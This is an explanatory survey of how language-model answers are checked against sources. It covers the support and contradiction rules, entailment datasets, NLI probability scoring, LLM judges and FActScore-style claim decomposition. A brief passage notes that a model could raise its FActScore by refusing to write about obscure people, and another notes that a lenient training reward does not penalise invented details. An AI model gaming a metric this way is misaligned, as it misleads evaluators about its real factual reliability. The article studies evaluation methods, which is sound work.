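# Checking model claims by contradiction or by entailment

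## The two rules and the three possible verdicts

Large language models sometimes make statements that their source material does not support. People who build or evaluate these models therefore use checkers to compare answers with a source, which may be a supplied document, a set of retrieved web pages or a page that the answer cites. A checker may be a person, a small classifier or another large language model working from written instructions. It gives a verdict on each claim in the answer, where a claim is one statement that can be true or false.

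Checkers commonly use one of two rules to decide which claims pass. Under the support rule, a claim passes only if the source supports it, while the contradiction rule allows any claim the source doesn't contradict. The rules give different results only when the source neither supports nor contradicts the claim.

### One answer, two scores

Suppose a web page contains three facts about a footbridge: it opened in 1987, it carries about 4,000 walkers a day, and it closed for six months in 2019 after an inspector found cracks. A model given this page answers that the bridge opened in 1987, that a local engineer designed it, that it carries 9,000 walkers a day, and that it once closed for a while.

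The opening year is *supported*, because a careful reader of the page would conclude that it is true. The figure of 9,000 is *contradicted*, because it and the page cannot both be right. The claim about the engineer is *neutral*, meaning neither supported nor contradicted, because the page doesn't mention who designed the bridge. Some papers call this "not enough information", "inconclusive" or "unverifiable". The last claim is also supported, though it is much vaguer than the page, because a bridge that shut for six months in 2019 did once close for a while.

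| Claim in the answer | Verdict | Support rule | Contradiction rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1987 | supported | pass | pass |
| A local engineer designed it | neutral | fail | pass |
| It carries 9,000 walkers a day | contradicted | fail | fail |
| It once closed for a while | supported | pass | pass |
| Score | | 2/4 | 3/4 |

The table has no row for the cracks because the answer doesn't mention them. A rule that only passes or fails the answer's claims can't detect a source fact that the answer omits.

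The two scores differ by a quarter, and the claim about the engineer accounts for the whole difference. In general, if an answer has *n* claims, of which *s* are supported, *c* contradicted and *u* neutral, then *s* + *c* + *u* = *n*. The support rule gives *s*/*n*, and the contradiction rule gives (*n* − *c*)/*n*, which equals (*s* + *u*)/*n*. The difference is always *u*/*n*, the share of neutral claims. So the contradiction rule never gives the lower score, and the two scores are equal only when the source supports or contradicts every claim in the answer.

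When the gap between the two scores varies from answer to answer, the choice of rule can also change which model ranks higher. Suppose one model makes three supported claims about the bridge and gets the number of walkers wrong, so it scores 3/4 under either rule. A second model makes two supported claims and two that are not on the page, about an engineer and a steel deck. It ranks below the first model under the support rule, with 2/4, but above it under the contradiction rule, with 4/4.

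The choice of rule can determine which model scores higher in an evaluation. When the score is used as a training reward, the choice also determines whether the model loses reward for inventing a plausible engineer. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) uses the lenient rule in training. Under its scoring prompt, a response that includes information absent from the document still gets the full point, provided that the document does not contradict it.

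Some checkers give one verdict on the whole answer instead of a share of claims. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) states the support rule this way, so that an answer fails if it contains at least one claim that the reference text does not entail. The footbridge answer then fails under both rules because of the 9,000 figure. If the model corrects that figure, the answer passes under the contradiction rule but still fails under the support rule because of the claim about the engineer. The identity above does not hold for these all-or-nothing verdicts, and one neutral claim in a long answer can be enough to make the two rules give different verdicts.

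### Where the labels came from

The verdicts come from research on textual entailment, which studies whether a reader can infer one text from another. In the 2000s, a series of public competitions called the PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment challenges gave systems pairs of short texts and asked whether the first entailed the second. In *The Third PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, Giampiccolo, Magnini and colleagues (2007) say that the first text entails the second if a reader with a common understanding of language and common background knowledge would infer that the second is most likely true. Very probable inferences counted as "yes". If the second text included any part that the reader could not infer, the label was "no".

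In the first text of one of their pairs, an Italian digital rights group has asked the government to investigate Sony. The second text states that Italy's government investigates Sony. The label is "no", although nothing in the first text rules the investigation out. This kind of two-way labeling is the same as the support rule, and it gives unproven statements the same label as refuted ones.

Voorhees (2008) objected to this merging in *Contradictions and Justifications*. The third challenge had included an optional pilot, evaluated at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Systems in the pilot chose between "yes", "no" and "unknown", with "no" reserved for contradictions. According to the organisers' page at Stanford NLP, the aim was to push systems to make more precise distinctions. The fourth challenge adopted the three-way task, and the fifth kept it alongside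 the two-way version (Bentivogli, Dagan and colleagues, *The Fifth PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*).

The pilot's answer key can be used to illustrate the identity from the footbridge example. Of its 800 pairs, 51% were "yes", 40% "unknown" and 9% "no". If each pair were a claim in an answer, that answer would score 51% under the support rule and 91% (51% + 40%) under the contradiction rule. Because the organisers chose the pairs so that about half were entailments, these proportions don't show what to expect from a model's answers.

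People do not always agree on the verdicts either. Two NIST assessors labelled every pair independently and gave the same label 83% of the time. Voorhees lists disputes over whether Hollywood was equivalent to Los Angeles and whether feuding members of one party were "opponents". Of the 136 disagreements, 82 were between "yes" and "unknown", 43 between "unknown" and "no", and only 11 between "yes" and "no". A dispute between "yes" and "unknown" affects only the support score, while one between "unknown" and "no" affects only the contradiction score. Since disputes between "yes" and "no" affect both, the assessors would have split on 93 pairs under the support rule and 54 under the contradiction rule. Contradictions were rare, however. Both assessors answered "no" on just 66 pairs, so there were nearly as many disputed contradictions as agreed ones.

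*Finding Contradictions in Text* (de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning, 2008) proposes that two texts contradict each other when they are extremely unlikely to be true together. The researchers found the logical definition, which requires that no possible world make both texts true, too strict to be useful. Under their definition, "Sally sold a boat to John" contradicts "John sold a boat to Sally", even though each might have sold the other a boat.

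They added that the two texts must concern the same event. A statement that Pluto's moon is about 25 miles across does not conflict with one that Titan measures 5,100 kilometres. A checker looking for contradictions therefore has to establish first that the texts are about the same thing. This hardly matters for entailment, since a text about Pluto's moon gives no support to a statement about Titan. The verdict on the 9,000 walkers similarly assumes that both figures describe the same bridge on a typical day. Under strict logic, one count could come from a festival weekend, so the figures need not conflict. The looser definition sensibly ignores that possibility.

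*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) brought the labels to large-scale fact-checking with a dataset of 185,445 claims. Annotators wrote the claims from Wikipedia sentences and deliberately altered many of the claims. Other annotators then marked each claim as supported, refuted or "not enough info" and, for the first two labels, picked out the sentences that justified the choice. Under their guideline, they judged whether those sentences alone gave strong reason to believe the claim true, or stronger reason to believe it false.

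One FEVER example shows how much the border between contradicted and neutral depends on convention. The claim is "Shakira is Canadian" and the evidence describes her as a Colombian singer. Many readers would call that a contradiction, and it would probably count as one under the 2008 definition. Thorne and colleagues advised annotators to label it "not enough info", because a person can hold two citizenships and annotators were supposed to set aside their own knowledge of the world. The claim fails the support rule with either label, but whether it passes the contradiction rule depends on which guideline the checker follows.

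Later datasets have mostly kept the three labels, though some merge them or add another. *TRUE* (2022), a benchmark assembled from earlier datasets, merges refuted and neutral claims into a single "inconsistent" class, returning to the two-way label of the early challenges. *AVERITEC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023), which contains 4,568 claims taken from real fact-checks, adds a fourth label for conflicting evidence and for claims that are technically true but mislead by leaving out important context. Saying that a bridge "once closed for a while" without mentioning the cracks is a mild example of such a misleading claim.

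### The source and the world

Each of these verdicts describes how a claim relates to a particular text, so changing the text may change the verdict. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021), in *Get Your Vitamin C!*, built a dataset of such cases from Wikipedia sentences before and after an edit. In one example, the older sentence supports the claim that Toyota had sold fewer than 5 million Prius cars, because it gives 4.7 million, and the newer one contradicts it, because it gives 5.264 million. A classifier they trained on FEVER alone changed its verdict in only 56% of such pairs; adding their own examples to the training raised this to 86%.

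Agreement with a source is usually called *faithfulness*, and agreement with the world is called *factuality*. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) recommends keeping the two apart, and the footbridge example shows why. If the web page has the date wrong and the bridge opened in 1986, the model's "1987" is faithful but false, and the correct date would fail both rules. If a local engineer did design the bridge, the model's claim about the engineer is true, but the verdict is still neutral.

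*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives a clearer example. A model receives a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and, when asked where he lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries would mark this as an error because it contradicts the passage, but one who works on general question answering would accept it.

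"Hallucination", the usual word for such errors, covers both distinctions. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) used it for any part of a summary that the input document does not support. An *intrinsic* hallucination misuses material from the document, while an *extrinsic* one adds something the document does not contain. Their intrinsic category is broader than contradiction. For example, one system called the politician Zac Goldsmith a "former London mayoral candidate" when summarising an article that did not confirm whether he had been one. They class this as intrinsic, although it is neutral under the three verdicts above.

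Later writers made the two definitions stricter. For Ji and colleagues, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one is a claim that the source neither supports nor contradicts. If the source dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019, a summary that gives the date as 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination. If the source never mentions Chinese vaccine trials, a summary that adds them contains an extrinsic one. This is now the usual reading, and the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) follows it. Under these definitions, the contradiction rule catches only intrinsic hallucinations, while the support rule catches both kinds.

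An extrinsic addition may be correct. One summariser that Maynez and colleagues examined correctly added the year 2016 to a London mayoral election whose date the article did not give. They were willing to accept such additions when true, but few were. Over 90% of the hallucinations from their best system were erroneous. That figure describes summarisers from 2020 and should not be applied to current models.

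To interpret a statement that a model "hallucinates" in some share of its answers, we need to know which rule was used to count hallucinations. The 2020 definition uses the support rule, which counts every unsupported span. Liu and colleagues sort claims into true, false and unknown relative to a chosen reference and, following the contradiction rule, count only the false ones.

Valjakka and colleagues measured how much the choice of rule can change a result. People labeled 900 answers to quiz-style questions as factually correct or not, and language models then labeled the same answers using only a short reference answer. One prompt treated anything the reference did not support as a hallucination. Another counted only contradictions and specific details that were factually false, which made it somewhat stricter than the plain contradiction rule. On the 300 answers from one model, OpenAI's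 GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 110 under the first prompt and 20 under the second. Its agreement with the human labels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.306 to 0.779.

The rise does not show that the second prompt is better in general, because the human labels were for factual correctness, which is also what the judge checks under the second prompt. The first prompt might have agreed better with labels for support. The references were also very short, so almost any true elaboration fell outside them. Under the first prompt, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged only 27 of the same 300 answers, and its agreement with the human labels was already 0.712. The two judges therefore applied something close to two different rules under the same instruction, which is a more awkward problem for anyone who relies on such judges.

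## How an inference model scores a claim against a text

Many checkers get their verdicts from a natural language inference (NLI) model, a classifier with the same three labels as the later entailment challenges. The model takes the source, then the claim, and returns three probabilities: *E*, that the source entails the claim; *C*, that it contradicts the claim; and *N*, that it does neither. The order of the texts matters. A page stating that the footbridge closed for six months in 2019 entails the claim that it once closed for a while, but a page with only the vaguer sentence would not entail the detailed one.

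The model is usually a pre-trained network with a few hundred million parameters, such as DeBERTa, and is much smaller than the models whose answers it checks. It processes the source and the claim together and computes a raw score for each label. The softmax function then converts these scores into probabilities that add up to one, by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all three exponentials. Suppose the claim that a local engineer designed the bridge gets raw scores of 0 for entailment, 3 for neutral and 1 for contradiction. The exponentials are 1, 20.09 and 2.72. Dividing each by their sum, 23.8, gives *E* = 0.042, *N* = 0.844 and *C* = 0.114.

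A checker needs a threshold to turn these numbers into a pass or fail. Under the support rule it could pass any claim with *E* above 0.5, and under the contradiction rule any claim with *C* below 0.5. The claim about the engineer then fails the support rule and passes the contradiction rule, as it should. Since the probabilities add up to one, *C* below 0.5 means the same as *E* + *N* above 0.5.

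### How people wrote the training pairs

Training adjusts the network on each pair to raise the probability of the label that people chose. The model's outputs therefore depend heavily on how those people chose the labels.

In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) built the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) from photo captions. They showed online workers a caption without its photo and asked for three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", their sample answers were "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch". About 2,500 workers produced some 570,000 pairs.

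The couch caption contradicts the original only if both describe the same event, as in the 2008 definition of contradiction. Bowman and colleagues chose this assumption knowing that either choice had odd results. If the sentences could describe different events, "a boat sank in the Pacific" and "a boat sank in the Atlantic" wouldn't contradict each other, and only broad general statements could. But assuming a single event means that a sentence about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the US Supreme Court contradicts one about having a sandwich for lunch, because no event fits both. Using photos kept this problem small, since both captions had to describe the same scene.

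*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) extended the method to ten kinds of written and spoken English, including telephone conversations, travel guides and fiction, in a corpus of 433,000 pairs called MultiNLI. Annotators were again told to write sentences about "the situation or event in the line", so the same-event assumption carried over.

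The assumption suits captions better than documents. When a checker compares a claim with every sentence of a long page, most of the pairs concern different facts, and a model with this training may report a contradiction when the sentence is only about a different subject. *Trustworthy RAG* (2026), which describes a checker for answers based on retrieved documents, reports this behaviour in bart-large-mnli, an NLI model trained on MultiNLI. The model gave a contradiction probability of about 0.99 to both genuine contradictions and unrelated text. The developers therefore based their factuality score on entailment. A checker that applied the contradiction rule to this model's raw output would fail claims because a sentence was about something else, although the rule is meant to fail only claims that the text contradicts.

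People also agree least on the neutral label. Four more workers labelled each of about 57,000 SNLI pairs. Agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral. The NIST assessors had the same difficulty.

Later datasets made the pairs harder. *Adversarial NLI* (ANLI, 2019) contains three rounds of examples that people wrote to make the current model fail, with a new model trained after each round. VitaminC, Schuster and colleagues' collection of Wikipedia edits, has nearly 490,000 pairs of claims and evidence. Since the verdict on a claim changes with the edit, the label can't be determined from the claim's wording alone. The researchers also asked annotators to avoid copying exact figures where possible. If the evidence gave a number of coronavirus cases, the claim might say that there were "more than" some smaller number, and the model would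 have to compare the two.

### Which probability to use

Early attempts at checking summaries with NLI models used *E* and ignored the other two probabilities. In *SUMMAC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) tested alternatives to using *E* alone. Their method splits the document and the summary into sentences and runs the NLI model on every pair. The simplest version finds each summary sentence's highest *E* across all the document's sentences, then averages these values. One three-sentence summary in the paper gets 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04. The average is 0.67, and the low value shows which sentence lacks support. A more elaborate version counts how many document sentences fall into each of 50 probability bands and learns a weight for each band.

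They evaluated this second version on six datasets of summaries using balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of consistent summaries that the checker passes and the share of inconsistent ones that it flags. Random guessing scores 50. The columns below show results for three NLI models that differ in their training data.

| Probabilities used | MultiNLI and VitaminC | ANLI | MultiNLI |
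|---|---|---|---|
| *E* only | 74.4 | 69.2 | 72.6 |
| *C* only | 72.5 | 69.2 | 72.6 |
| *N* only | 71.2 | 55.8 | 66.4 |
| *E* and *C* | 74.0 | 70.2 | 73.0 |
| All three | 74.0 | 69.7 | 73.0 |

Entailment alone did best with the best model, and adding contradiction helped the other two slightly. These results are for 2021 models, and differences of half a point mean little. The second row is still surprising, because *C* alone matched *E* alone for two of the three models. The benchmark follows the support rule, so it counts a summary as inconsistent if it adds correct background information, even though such additions contradict nothing in the document. The same-event assumption may partly explain the match. If a model gives high contradiction scores to unrelated sentences, an invented detail will score high against many sentences in the document.

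Fortier-Dubois and Rosati (2022), in *Using contradictions improves question answering systems*, obtained a similar result when they used NLI scores to pick answers to questions about a passage. On the 20% of questions where each system was most confident, average accuracy across nine multiple-choice datasets was 94.8% with *C* alone and 93.5% with *E* alone. The neutral score had almost no effect. Choosing between answers probably favours *C*, because wrong options in a reading test often contradict the passage, whereas details that a summariser invents may not contradict the source.

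Steen, Opitz and colleagues (2023), in *With a Little Push, NLI Models can Robustly and Efficiently Predict Faithfulness*, subtracted the probability of contradiction, *C*, from the probability of entailment, *E*. The score runs from −1 for a clear contradiction to 1 for clear support, and a mostly neutral text scores near 0. For example, a text with *E* = 0.05, *N* = 0.90 and *C* = 0.05 and another with *E* = 0.05, *N* = 0.05 and *C* = 0.90 both score 0.05 on entailment alone. Subtraction gives 0 for the first text, which is mostly neutral, and −0.85 for the second, which contradicts the claim.

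They tested the score on nine datasets of summaries, dialogue and paraphrases. They measured AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen faithful text scores higher than a randomly chosen unfaithful one, multiplied here by 100. Subtracting *C* raised AUC by 1.9 points on average and by 9.1 on DialFact, a dialogue dataset. AUC fell by about a point on two datasets, but both drops were within the margin of error.

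The distribution of scores explains the gain. About 2,700 texts that people had judged faithful had an *E* near zero, as low as the worst errors. The model scored almost all of these texts as neutral. But nearly all the texts it scored as contradictions were unfaithful. A high *C* was therefore much better evidence of an error than a low *E*.

One of the dialogue examples shows how a faithful text can be neutral. The source states that American pancakes are similar to Scotch pancakes, and the reply is "yes, i love american pancakes, they are like scotch pancakes". Annotators ignored the pleasantry, judged only the factual part, and called the reply faithful. A strict NLI model can't label the whole reply as entailed, because the source contains nothing about what the speaker loves.

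This limits how general the result is. Ranking neutral texts above contradicted ones helps when annotators accept some of the neutral texts. It would have helped much less if they had failed every neutral text, as a strict support rule requires. AUC also needs no threshold, but a checker that passes or fails texts by this score does, and the choice of threshold determines which rule it applies. A checker that passes only texts scoring above 0.5 requires support, while lowering the threshold to −0.5 lets neutral texts pass too.

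Neutral probability still affects *E* − *C*, because a high *N* leaves little probability for entailment or contradiction and keeps the score near zero. The ratio *E*/(*E* + *C*) lacks this safeguard because it leaves out *N*. Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar (2026) used this ratio in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* to check 2,035 scientific and clinical claims with a DeBERTa model. They retrieved five sentences for each claim, added up the entailment and contradiction probabilities with weights for relevance, and counted a ratio of 0.52 or more as support. One claim received the verdict "Support" even though 97% of its weighted probability was neutral, because the remaining 3% split about 55 to 45 in favour of entailment.

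The checker recognised only 5% of the neutral claims. It found 89% of the contradictions, but only 15% of its contradiction verdicts were correct. The researchers left *N* out for a sensible reason, which was that one supporting sentence shouldn't lose to four irrelevant ones. But they chose the method on a development set with no neutral claims, so this failure could not show up. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) handles irrelevant sentences by subtracting the highest *C* in the source from the highest *E*, which leaves neutral claims near zero.

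### Word cues, long sources and numbers

A worker who has to write a definitely false sentence can often negate the original. A model trained on many such pairs may treat "no" or "not" in a claim as a sign of contradiction, whatever the source contains. People also wrote the claims in the FEVER dataset to order, and Schuster and colleagues cite earlier work in which a classifier did unexpectedly well on that dataset without being given any evidence.

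Steen and colleagues found a similar cue in the pronoun "I". In one dialogue dataset, their NLI model tended to give lower scores to replies that contained the pronoun (a correlation of −0.32), while human verdicts had almost no correlation with it (−0.03). They then added stock conversational phrases to training pairs without changing the labels, which, together with their other changes, weakened the model's correlation to −0.19.

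Long sources can also make the scores less reliable. An NLI model given the whole document and the whole three-sentence summary gave an entailment probability of 0.91, even though one sentence was unsupported. With the simple version of the method by Laban and colleagues, a model trained only on MultiNLI scored 56.4 on whole texts and 70.3 on pairs of sentences. With VitaminC added to the training, the model scored 72.1 on both, so the weakness came partly from the training data.

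Splitting the source makes some claims harder to check, because the evidence for or against them is spread across several sentences. *MiniCheck* (2024) gives the example of an interview about airlines that blame delays on the weather and on labour problems. A guest accepts the weather excuse but not the labour one. A summary states that experts disagree with the airlines about both. To catch the error, a checker has to combine the exchange about the airlines' excuses with the guest's reply.

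Numbers remain difficult even for newer systems. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) used 29,320 human-labelled claims to test a checker that their company sells. The checker included a separate rule for comparing the numbers in a claim with those in the source. This rule caught 29 unsupported claims and wrongly rejected 107 supported ones. These were just under half a percent of the unsupported and supported claims respectively, so the rule's benefit and harm roughly cancelled out.

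### Trained checkers and language models as judges

Newer verifiers are often either small models trained for checking or large language models that follow written instructions. *MiniCheck* describes a well-known family of trained checkers. For their training data, GPT-4 wrote documents in which each fact in a claim depended on two sentences. It then rewrote the document without one of the two, so that the claim was no longer fully supported. These negative examples teach the model to notice missing evidence, so most of them are neutral in the terms used here.

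The developers added 21,000 pairs from ANLI and merged "contradiction" and "neutral" into a single label, "unsupported". They dropped the contradiction class because contradictions were rare in their benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, which consists mainly of sentences written by language models. SNLI and MultiNLI, by contrast, were designed so that a third of their pairs are contradictions. With the merged label, a checker can apply only the support rule, as with the two-way labels of the early entailment challenges.

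On LLM-AggreFact, the best model from *MiniCheck* (2024) had a balanced accuracy of 74.7, compared with 75.3 for GPT-4 and about 61 for two models trained on ordinary NLI data. Checking the 13,000 test claims cost 24 cents with the *MiniCheck* model and $107 with GPT-4.

Scores have risen slowly since then. A later 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck model reached 77.4, and a 1-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning reached 78.1, according to *ThinknCheck* (2026). By mid-November 2026, the best systems, nimble-v4-max and the checker from Hobbs and Hinson, scored about 79.5. The first is a "decision model", which picks an answer from a fixed list and attaches a probability to it. Hobbs and Hinson put the margin of error for their own score at about a point either way, so the ranking of the top systems means little.

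Systems that average near 80 also have very uneven results across the eleven component datasets. The leading systems score around 90 on one dataset and around 60 on another, whose claims came from experts' questions. Source length still matters too. One commercial decision model scored 80.2 on sources under 200 words and 74.7 on sources of 800 words or more, although the mix of datasets differs somewhat between the two groups. A good average also does not carry over to new material. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck scored 50.0, no better than guessing, and the 1-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 64.7.

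Two verifiers with similar balanced accuracy can make different errors. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with a decision model called Jev on 495 claims. Astra's balanced accuracy was 73.8 and Jev's was 73.3, but Astra passed 14.1% of the unsupported claims and Jev passed 23.2%. Jev rejected fewer supported claims and cost 187 times less. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of Reddit's AI search, MiniCheck flagged 28.8% of claims as unsupported and a language model judge flagged 11.0%.

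When a language model is the judge, its instructions determine the rule for accepting a claim. Do Rosario and Atef told both systems to reject a claim if any important part of it was missing from the evidence or conflicted with it, which is the support rule. A judge may return only a label, without probabilities. OpenAI's interface did not provide probabilities for Astra, so a checker built on Astra could not calculate *E* − *C* or adjust a threshold.

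LLM-AggreFact has only two labels, so its results don't separate errors on contradicted claims from errors on neutral ones. Demir and Canbaz (2026) measured accuracy on each type in *When Citations Mislead?* They gave seven language models the full text of decisions by New York's highest court and 3,396 short claims about them. A language model had written the claims, making the neutral ones by adding a plausible precedent, argument or detail that was absent from the text. The seven models correctly labeled 97.8% of supported claims, 94.3% of contradicted claims and 79.2% of neutral claims.

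We can use the full breakdown of the models' mistakes to calculate how often each rule would have been wrong. For example, the contradiction rule gets a neutral claim wrong only if the model labels it refuted.

| True label | Wrong result under the support rule | Wrong result under the contradiction rule |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| Contradicted | 4.3% | 5.7% |
| Neutral | 15.4% | 5.4% |

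Most of the difference comes from neutral claims that the models accepted as supported. Only the support rule depends on telling neutral claims from supported ones, so it is harder for these models to apply. This doesn't show which rule is better, because the contradiction rule gets its lower error rate by passing the invented precedents, as it is designed to do.

The rates behind the 15.4% average vary widely. Gemini 3 Flash accepted 3.7% of the neutral claims as supported, while the older Llama 3.3 70B accepted 48.8%. The researchers had also used Gemini 3 Flash to build the dataset, which may have helped it. Some of the errors are debatable. One claim described a conviction for leaving the scene of a personal injury accident, and the decision cited only the section of the traffic law that covers this offence. The official label was neutral, but a lawyer who knew the statute might well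 call the claim supported. The correct label depends on how much background knowledge a careful reader may use.

Other tests also show that the neutral label is difficult, with one exception. In *DeepSciVerify* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2 out of 100 on scientific claims when every claim was either supported or contradicted, and 81.1 when the test included neutral claims. Some of that drop is expected from adding a third option, and the full test set had only 91 items. The exception is a test on 2,035 scientific and clinical claims that the DeBERTa model failed on. The small language model Qwen3 8B recognised 96% of the neutral claims, 80% of the contradicted ones and 63% of the supported ones. Llama 3.1 8B recognised 93% of the neutral claims and 39% of the contradicted ones. As Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues acknowledge, all the neutral claims came from one dataset and all the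 contradicted ones from another, so the comparison may partly reflect the subject matter. These small models also tended to answer "not enough evidence" when uncertain, which raises their scores on neutral claims and lowers them on the others.

All these figures depend on the verifier having the right text. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) reports a test of Claude Opus 4.8 on 63 claims from AVERITEC, a dataset of real fact-checks. The model's accuracy was 87.3% with the evidence that human fact-checkers had used, 81.0% with no evidence, and 38.1% with sentences from a simple keyword search. It could therefore judge most of the claims from what it had learned in training, and irrelevant sentences lowered its accuracy more than having no source did. A verifier that follows its instructions strictly will also call a true claim neutral if the search missed the page that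 supports it.

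## Splitting an answer into claims and counting the supported ones

A verifier judges one claim at a time, but an answer may run to several paragraphs and mix correct statements with wrong ones. Most checkers of long answers therefore begin with *decomposition*, splitting the answer into separate claims. They then look for evidence on each claim, judge whether the source supports it, and report *factual precision*, the share of claims that are supported. The way the answer is split affects the score because it determines both the wording that the verifier judges and the number of claims in the denominator.

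### FActScore

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, set the pattern that most later methods follow. They asked language models to write biographies of people who have Wikipedia pages, then scored each biography in four steps:

1. A program divides the biography into sentences, and a language model breaks each sentence into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information.
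2. For each fact, a search system picks the five most relevant passages from the person's Wikipedia page.
3. A second language model receives the passages and the fact, followed by the question "True or False?"
4. The program divides the number of supported facts by the number of all facts.

This share is the *s*/*n* of the footbridge example. A model's FActScore is the average of these shares over all the people it wrote about. In the paper's opening example, one model's biography of the actress Bridget Moynahan scores 66.7% and another's 10.0%. A checker that gave each biography a single verdict would fail both and not show the difference between them.

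The score applies the support rule. Human annotators chose "not supported" both when Wikipedia showed that a fact was wrong and when they could not verify it, so the label merges contradicted and neutral claims. One sentence in their instructions calls Moynahan an actress, model and producer. The Wikipedia passage beside it mentions acting and modelling but not producing, and the corrected sentence drops "producer". The contradiction rule would have allowed the word, since an actress can also produce films. The automatic version also merges contradicted and neutral claims, because its question allows only two answers. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) describes the method as a detector of intrinsic hallucinations, but under the support rule it catches extrinsic ones too.

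Some neutral claims count as unsupported only because Wikipedia leaves things out. Min and colleagues searched the rest of the web for 30 unsupported claims about little-known people and found that three were true, including one about the title of a memoir.

Refusals do not lower the score, because the average covers only the people the model wrote about. A model could raise its score by refusing to write about obscure people. When asked about 500 people, GPT-4 answered 88% of the requests with about 61 facts each, and ChatGPT answered 84% with 37 facts each, but their scores were almost equal, at 73.1 and 71.6. The researchers recommend publishing the refusal rate and the average number of facts next to the score.

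The software also has an optional penalty for short answers, which is on by default according to the package's PyPI page, *FActScore*. In uithub's copy of the code, if an answer has *n* facts and *n* is 10 or less, the program multiplies its score by exp(1 − 10/*n*). An answer with ten facts keeps its full score, one with five keeps 37% of it, and one with two keeps 2%. The script that reproduces the published figures leaves the penalty out.

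Human annotators gave InstructGPT a score of 42.5, ChatGPT 58.3 and PerplexityAI, an early search-based assistant, 71.5. The automatic version, with ChatGPT as the judge, gave 47.6, 65.1 and 72.3. Most of its errors were unsupported facts that it marked as supported, which raised the scores. A smaller LLaMA model, combined with a second test based on word probabilities, judged individual facts less accurately, but its scores for InstructGPT and ChatGPT were within 1.4 points of the human ones. This happened because its errors in the two directions roughly cancelled out, so an accurate average is weak evidence that the individual verdicts are right. Its score for PerplexityAI was about 10 points too low.

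The absolute scores also depend heavily on the parts of the pipeline. Lage and Ostermann compared three set-ups on the same GPT-4 biographies and got scores of 73.1, 59.9 and 50.1. The first two used the same splitter with different verifiers, while the third replaced both with open models. The rankings hardly changed across ten models, and the new scores correlated with the older ones at above 0.99. A FActScore can show which of two models did better under one set-up, but "73% of its facts are supported" means little unless we know which set-up produced it.

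### How later methods changed the steps

SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator; Wei and colleagues, 2024) uses Google Search in place of Wikipedia so that it can check answers on many subjects. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) reports that SAFE splits sentences with FActScore's prompt and then calls a language model twice more for each claim, first to replace vague references such as pronouns and then to check whether the claim is relevant enough to verify. To find evidence, a language model writes a search query, looks at the results and refines the query. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) copies this procedure with five queries per claim and three results per query.

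SAFE labels the relevant claims "supported" or "not supported", so it also merges contradicted claims with neutral ones. Song and colleagues found that the relevance check sometimes removed claims that SAFE could have verified. They also found the extra calls slow. Running GPT-4 on one claim at a time took 35 minutes for 100 claims.

Web search gives SAFE current information, but the source can change between runs. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether models depart from their training data, uses fixed reference texts instead. Changing the source may matter less for rankings than for single verdicts. *FactAlign* (2024) describes a version of SAFE that searches Wikipedia. Its counts correlated with the original's at 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported claims.

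FActScore and SAFE try to extract everything in an answer, including opinions, advice and figures of speech. If an answer compares the plant pigment betacyanin to a superhero's cape, no source will support the comparison, so it counts against the model under the support rule. To avoid this problem, Song and colleagues designed VeriScore to extract only *verifiable claims*, which describe a single event or state with the details, such as time and place, that a reader needs to identify it. VeriScore gives the language model up to three sentences before the one it is splitting and one after, so that it can replace pronouns as it splits.

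The number of claims that pass the filter depends on the kind of text. VeriScore found 2.31 verifiable claims per sentence when models continued passages from non-fiction books, and 0.03 when they wrote stories. Three annotators compared its claim lists with SAFE's, choosing the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content. They preferred VeriScore's in 93% of 360 judgements. However, the comparison left out SAFE's relevance check, which might have removed some of the claims they disliked.

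VeriScore starts with three verdicts: supported, contradicted and inconclusive. A claim is contradicted if the evidence contradicts any part of it. Song and colleagues merged the last two verdicts into "unsupported" for the automatic score because their annotators found few contradictions. The filter narrows the gap between checking by contradiction and checking by entailment because it removes opinions and figures of speech, most of which the evidence neither supports nor contradicts.

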